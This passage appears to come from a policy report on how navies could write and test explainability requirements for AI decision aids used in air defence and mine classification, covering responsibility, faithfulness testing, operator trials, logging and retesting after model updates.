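| Supplier | Disclosure of training data, known failures and every change of version | Hiding a fault, or delivering less than the contract requires |
| Acquiring authority | Testing, limits on use, a decision on whether the task needs explanations | Error rates that it accepted or failed to measure |
| Those who set doctrine | Rules on when crews may rely on the advice | Rules that leave no time for a check the crew needs to make |
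| Commanding officer | Training the watch and restricting the aid when conditions change | Knowingly using the aid outside its limits |
| TAO | Checking what the available time allows | Ignoring evidence that he had time to read |

Only the last two people in the table are likely to be aboard when something goes wrong, so an inquiry that starts with the ship may never reach the others. Wood and Rebera write that responsibility "may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated". This is an attractive moral claim, and it means that blaming a supplier need not excuse a captain. In practice, though, each party can blame another until nobody faces any consequences.

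Naming people in advance would make that harder. A navy could require a named official to sign for each decision aid's error rate and limits before the aid goes to sea, just as a commanding officer designates every TAO in writing. If a TAO then fired at an airliner that the network had rated hostile, he would have to explain what he did in the minutes he had, and the official why six such ratings a month had seemed acceptable.

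## How could a navy specify and test the requirement?

Suppose a navy's contract requires only that "the system shall be explainable", and the supplier delivers a threat-ranking network with a chart of SHAP values beside each track. One tester passes it because an explanation appears on the screen, but another fails it because the tactical action officer (TAO) can't read the chart in the four seconds available to respond to a fast missile. The contract doesn't settle the disagreement because it doesn't state who has to understand what, or how quickly.

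According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), whether an explanation is satisfactory depends on the knowledge, needs and goals of the person receiving it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues argue that explaining is an interaction, not a property of a statement. A tester therefore can't judge an explanation from the software alone, and has to test it with a particular kind of user, on a specific task, under a time limit.

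The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already tells operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers can measure both, but the manual sets no pass marks. A general document can't easily set them because, as Hoffman and colleagues show, an acceptable success rate depends on the task. A spinal surgeon who succeeded 90% of the time would seem a miracle worker, but a carpal tunnel surgeon might get into trouble for any rate below that. They write that "metrics come from policy", so the navy has to choose its own pass marks.

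### Testing time and faithfulness

A time requirement should cover how long an officer takes to read the explanation as well as how long the computer takes to produce it. A tester can show an officer the display for two seconds during a busy scenario, blank the screen, and ask the officer for the main reason and any warning it showed. The ship's outside network link should be off during the test, because Babick's minimum condition for AI on a destroyer is that it works without that link.

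To test faithfulness, the tester removes the feature cited in the explanation and runs the network again. In the invented SHAP example above, the network gave a score of 0.9 to an aircraft that was closing fast, not answering IFF and outside the air corridor. Removing the corridor feature lowers the score to 0.7, while removing either of the other two instead lowers it to 0.4. If the main reason shown on the screen is "outside air corridor", the explanation fails, because each of the other two features affected the score more.

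A computer can repeat this deletion test on thousands of recorded tracks. To show with 95% confidence that the explanation names the wrong feature on fewer than 1% of tracks, the tester needs about 300 randomly chosen tracks with no failures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. Deleting a feature can produce a track that no real aircraft could follow, so the contract should also specify which values replace the deleted ones.

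It should also require the test to use the version that will go to sea. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists a similar measure called "drop column", in which engineers retrain the model without one input and see how much its output changes. But if engineers took the network that relied on track 2206's bearing and retrained it without that input, the new version could use IFF silence instead and give much the same scores. The drop-column result would then make the bearing look unimportant, although the original network depends on it.

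The guidebook also describes metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect. For example, adding a valid friendly IFF reply should lower an aircraft's threat rating, and changing its track number should not affect the rating. This tests the model's behaviour directly, so it would reveal some faulty reasoning even if the explanation didn't show it.

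### Testing what people understand

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a four-year programme on explainable AI that ended in 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its aim as systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Turek's slides from its last year, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for paid tasks.

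This work predates the language models that naval staffs now use, but its lessons about testing still apply. Turek reports that people preferred AI with explanations, that explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Results could also change over time, so one trial at delivery is not enough. Turek adds that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but the slides give no figures for this, and Chan's participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw reasons. A navy should therefore test this claim with its own crews.

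One test is to ask operators to predict what the software will do next. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and including unusual cases as well as typical ones. The raw score can be misleading, because an operator who knows nothing about the network can still predict it well. If he and the network each label 90% of tracks correctly, independently of each other, he can guess that the network will always agree with him and be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The tester should therefore look separately at tracks that the network gets wrong. Turek describes radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm's diagnoses of a collapsed lung. They predicted the algorithm better than they diagnosed the condition, which suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm.

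The most important test for a warship measures how often operators reject wrong advice planted by the testers. Suppose 20 officers each judge 50 tracks with explanations and 50 without, and each set contains five wrong recommendations. That gives 100 planted errors with explanations and 100 without. If the officers reject 80 of the 100 errors in either condition, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, or more if some officers are much more careful than others. The testers must also count how often officers reject good advice, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every error. Officers may be more suspicious in this trial than at sea because one recommendation in ten is wrong.

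Some of the planted errors should be in the explanations. Hoffman and colleagues describe a "glitch detector" task in which people look for mistakes in an explanation. A navy could show officers correct ratings with false reasons, such as a radar match that never happened, and see who notices.

A satisfaction questionnaire is cheaper than any of these tests but a poor basis for accepting a product. Hoffman and colleagues tried theirs on eight volunteers, who gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so it only weakly supports their conclusion that the scale is valid. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) reports that another scale was validated only in one small medical pilot. Even on a well-tested questionnaire, users could give a persuasive falsehood a high score.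 *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only where trust is justified, and a questionnaire can't establish that without a record of when the software was right.

### Testing uncertainty and sensor warnings

An officer can't tell from a threat score of 0.8 what is uncertain. The National Academies committee distinguishes between uncertainty about the data (which may be missing, old, noisy or contradictory), about how the software classifies them, about what will happen next, and about whether a chosen action will work. A contract should name the kinds of uncertainty that matter for the task.

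Testers can check the warnings about data by causing faults, such as switching off the IFF receiver, freezing a radar's height readings or replaying old data-link reports. They can then measure how soon a warning appears and whether the officer notices it. The contract also needs a limit on false warnings, because a crew will learn to ignore warnings if too many are false.

A navy would also need to compare the scores with what the tracks turned out to be. If a network gives 100 test tracks a score of about 0.8 and only 50 are hostile, the score is misleading even if the explanation is faithful. The wording of the score can also help. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. On a ship, a display reading "hostile in 40 of 50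 similar exercise tracks" would remind the officer that the number came from exercises.

Some evidence supports including this clause. According to the National Academies, Mercado's study of route planning for uncrewed vehicles found that adding information about uncertainty raised the rate at which people correctly rejected bad plans by 14%, but raised correct use of good plans by only 2%.

### Two specimen requirements

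The two requirements in the table are invented examples of how the clauses could look. A navy would need to run trials before choosing the numbers.

| Clause | Threat ranking in air defence | Mine classification |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | TAO and air-defence operators | Sonar analyst reviewing a finished search |
| Time | Nine in ten officers can repeat the main reason and any warning after a two-second look | The full explanation appears within 60 seconds of a request |
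| Content | At most eight words, with more on request | Highlighted patches, lengths of the object and its shadow, three similar training images |
| Faithfulness | On 95% of test tracks, deleting the named cue lowers the score at least as much as deleting any other cue | On 95% of test images labelled "mine", hiding the highlighted patches lowers the mine score more than hiding random patches of equal size |
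| Planted fault | The explanation names the bearing in a test copy that depends on it | The explanation marks the sand in a test copy that depends on it |
| Uncertainty and sensor faults | A warning appears within five seconds of 99% of simulated IFF, radar and data-link faults | The chart marks areas where poor sonar data or an unfamiliar seabed make the labels unreliable |
| Wrong advice | Officers reject 80% of planted errors and accept 90% of correct ratings | Analysts correct 95% of the planted errors they review and accept 90% of correct labels |
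| Record | Everything needed to replay the engagement | Everything needed to replay the search, including dismissed objects |

Much of the difference comes from how much time the user has. An analyst can wait a minute for an explanation, compare images and send a vehicle back for another look, so the navy can demand a higher rate of corrected errors. The inputs also differ, because a sonar image has no named cues like IFF.

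The dangerous mistakes also differ, because a threat-ranking network shows the crew every aircraft, even one it ranks too low, while a mine classifier may dismiss thousands of objects that nobody then examines. An explanation attached only to objects labelled "mine" can't help an analyst find a mine labelled "rock". Suppose the classifier dismisses 10,000 objects, ten of which are mines. An analyst who checks 500 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. The requirement should therefore also make the software list the dismissed objects that came closest to the threshold, so that the analyst can check those first. The list will still omit a mine that the network confidently labels a rock, so a navy also needs to measure the miss rate on known mines.

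### What the ship should record

An inquiry needs to reconstruct both the advice and the circumstances in which the officer received it. For each recommendation, the ship should keep:

- **Inputs.** Every value that the model received, with its source and time, including gaps and fault warnings.
- **Model version.** The exact model, along with the thresholds and doctrine settings in force.
- **Output.** The label, score and explanation, including any that the display left out.
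- **Screen.** What each console showed, for how long, and which track the operator had selected.
- **Action.** What the operator accepted, overrode or asked to see, and when, with the voice recordings on the same clock.

The screen record would preserve operators' selections for later inquiries. The Vincennes inquiry could not recover what the captain and his air-defence adviser had selected.

Limited storage is a weak reason not to record track data. Fifty tracks with 18 cues each, saved once a second at four bytes per number, take up about 310 megabytes a day. Raw video and sonar need far more space, so a ship might keep them only around alerts and engagements. The Department of Defense's guidebook compares such monitoring with an aircraft's flight recorder. According to the guidebook, developers often remove diagnostic instruments before a system enters service, but keeping them for AI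 may be worth the extra weight, power and cooling.

The guidebook also recommends model cards and data cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, known weaknesses and training data. They help an investigator understand how the model came to behave as it did, but they don't record what happened in a particular incident. To check the ship's own record, a tester can choose a random minute from an exercise and ask engineers who were not there to reproduce the scores and screens from the log.

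### What to retest after an update

The US Navy's Data Edge Collection Kit is meant to gather data aboard ships so that models can be retrained during operations. Navy secretary John Phelan discussed the kit in a February 2026 speech, but FedTech's account of the speech doesn't mention what the Navy would retest after an update or who would approve the update.

Approval of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that performance changes every time engineers retrain a model, and that they generally can't predict how or by how much. An update can introduce new mistakes even if it raises average accuracy. For example, an update that raises the number of correct labels on 1,000 test tracks from 950 to 960 may have fixed 30 old errors and introduced 20 new ones, on tracks where the crew had learned to trust the software.

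A retest of a new version of the network should list every track whose label changed, and someone should examine the new errors. The retest should repeat the faithfulness test, because the new version may reach the same label for a different reason. It should also cover any rule that uses the network's score. Before relying on the new version, the crew should see examples of what has changed and try to predict its output.

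The new training data need checking as well. If an operator accepts a wrong label and the ship sends it back as correct, the next version will learn the mistake. An enemy could also behave misleadingly near ships it knows are collecting data. The Department of Defense's manual requires tests against data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's data. It also requires independent testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see. This set should contain unfamiliar conditions and grow over time.

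Under the manual, each programme must plan which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. Testers must track versions, help detect drift in the incoming data promptly and help make it possible to return to an earlier version. These procedures do not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, so they leave out many planning agents and the chatbots that staff may use to draft plans. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is newer, but it concentrates on systems that remove or greatly reduce the role of human operators.

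The manual assigns testing to programme managers and test organisations, and it doesn't provide for a captain to approve a new model at sea. A sensible division would have an authority ashore approve each version and the captain decide when to install it. The captain could refuse an update just before a strait transit or go back to the old version, but could not approve a version that had failed its tests. If the ship lost its link to shore, it would keep its current version. A model retrained aboard could run with its outputs recorded but hidden from the crew until someone ashore had reviewed them.

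### Safeguards around the software, and the cost of delay

Probasco and colleagues propose five safeguards for military decision aids, all of which concern people and organisations:

1. Commanders set criteria for when a unit may use the aid, and withdraw it when conditions change.
2. Operators study and practise with the aid, and those who use it for lethal decisions could take an exam and receive a formal qualification.
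3. Commanders certify the whole unit frequently or continuously, using logs of how the aid performs.
4. Each unit has an AI safety officer who advises operators and passes on new information.
5. Units report incidents and harm, and the military considers publishing some of the reports.

None of these safeguards requires the software to explain each output, but they would still help with failures that an explanation can't reveal. Probasco and colleagues warn that a model can fail when conditions differ from its training data. For example, a model trained to find flooded buildings around Houston might do badly in Germany. Under the first safeguard, a commander who moved there could suspend its use.

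The third safeguard also catches changes that software tests would miss. Probasco and colleagues cite a press report that Israel used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. If a trial gave officers a minute for each track and a commander later gives them ten seconds, the trial's results no longer apply, even though the software is the same.

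One objection is that all this testing would delay useful tools. Phelan argued in the same speech that "slow decisions lose wars". If an enemy introduces a new drone in March and ships don't receive a retrained classifier until June, people could die because of the delay. The American strategy of January 2026 reflects this view, and its Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive many of these tests.

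Much of the testing is quick once the test data exist. Deleting each of 18 cues in turn on 1,000 tracks takes 18,000 runs, or 18 seconds on a computer that does 1,000 runs a second. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to automate as much as possible and to match the scope of testing to the risk. A navy could also release part of an update early, using the retrained classifier to alert the crew to the new drone while the old version continued to rate aircraft near airlanes.

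Trials with people are harder to speed up. At a minute per track, the planted-error trial takes each of the 20 officers less than two hours, but qualified TAOs are busy and someone has to write realistic scenarios. A navy could run the full trial only after major updates and test a few officers after minor ones. If it can't spare even those few, it won't know how often its officers would catch a wrong rating, so it could limit the aid to cases where the crew can check a second source.
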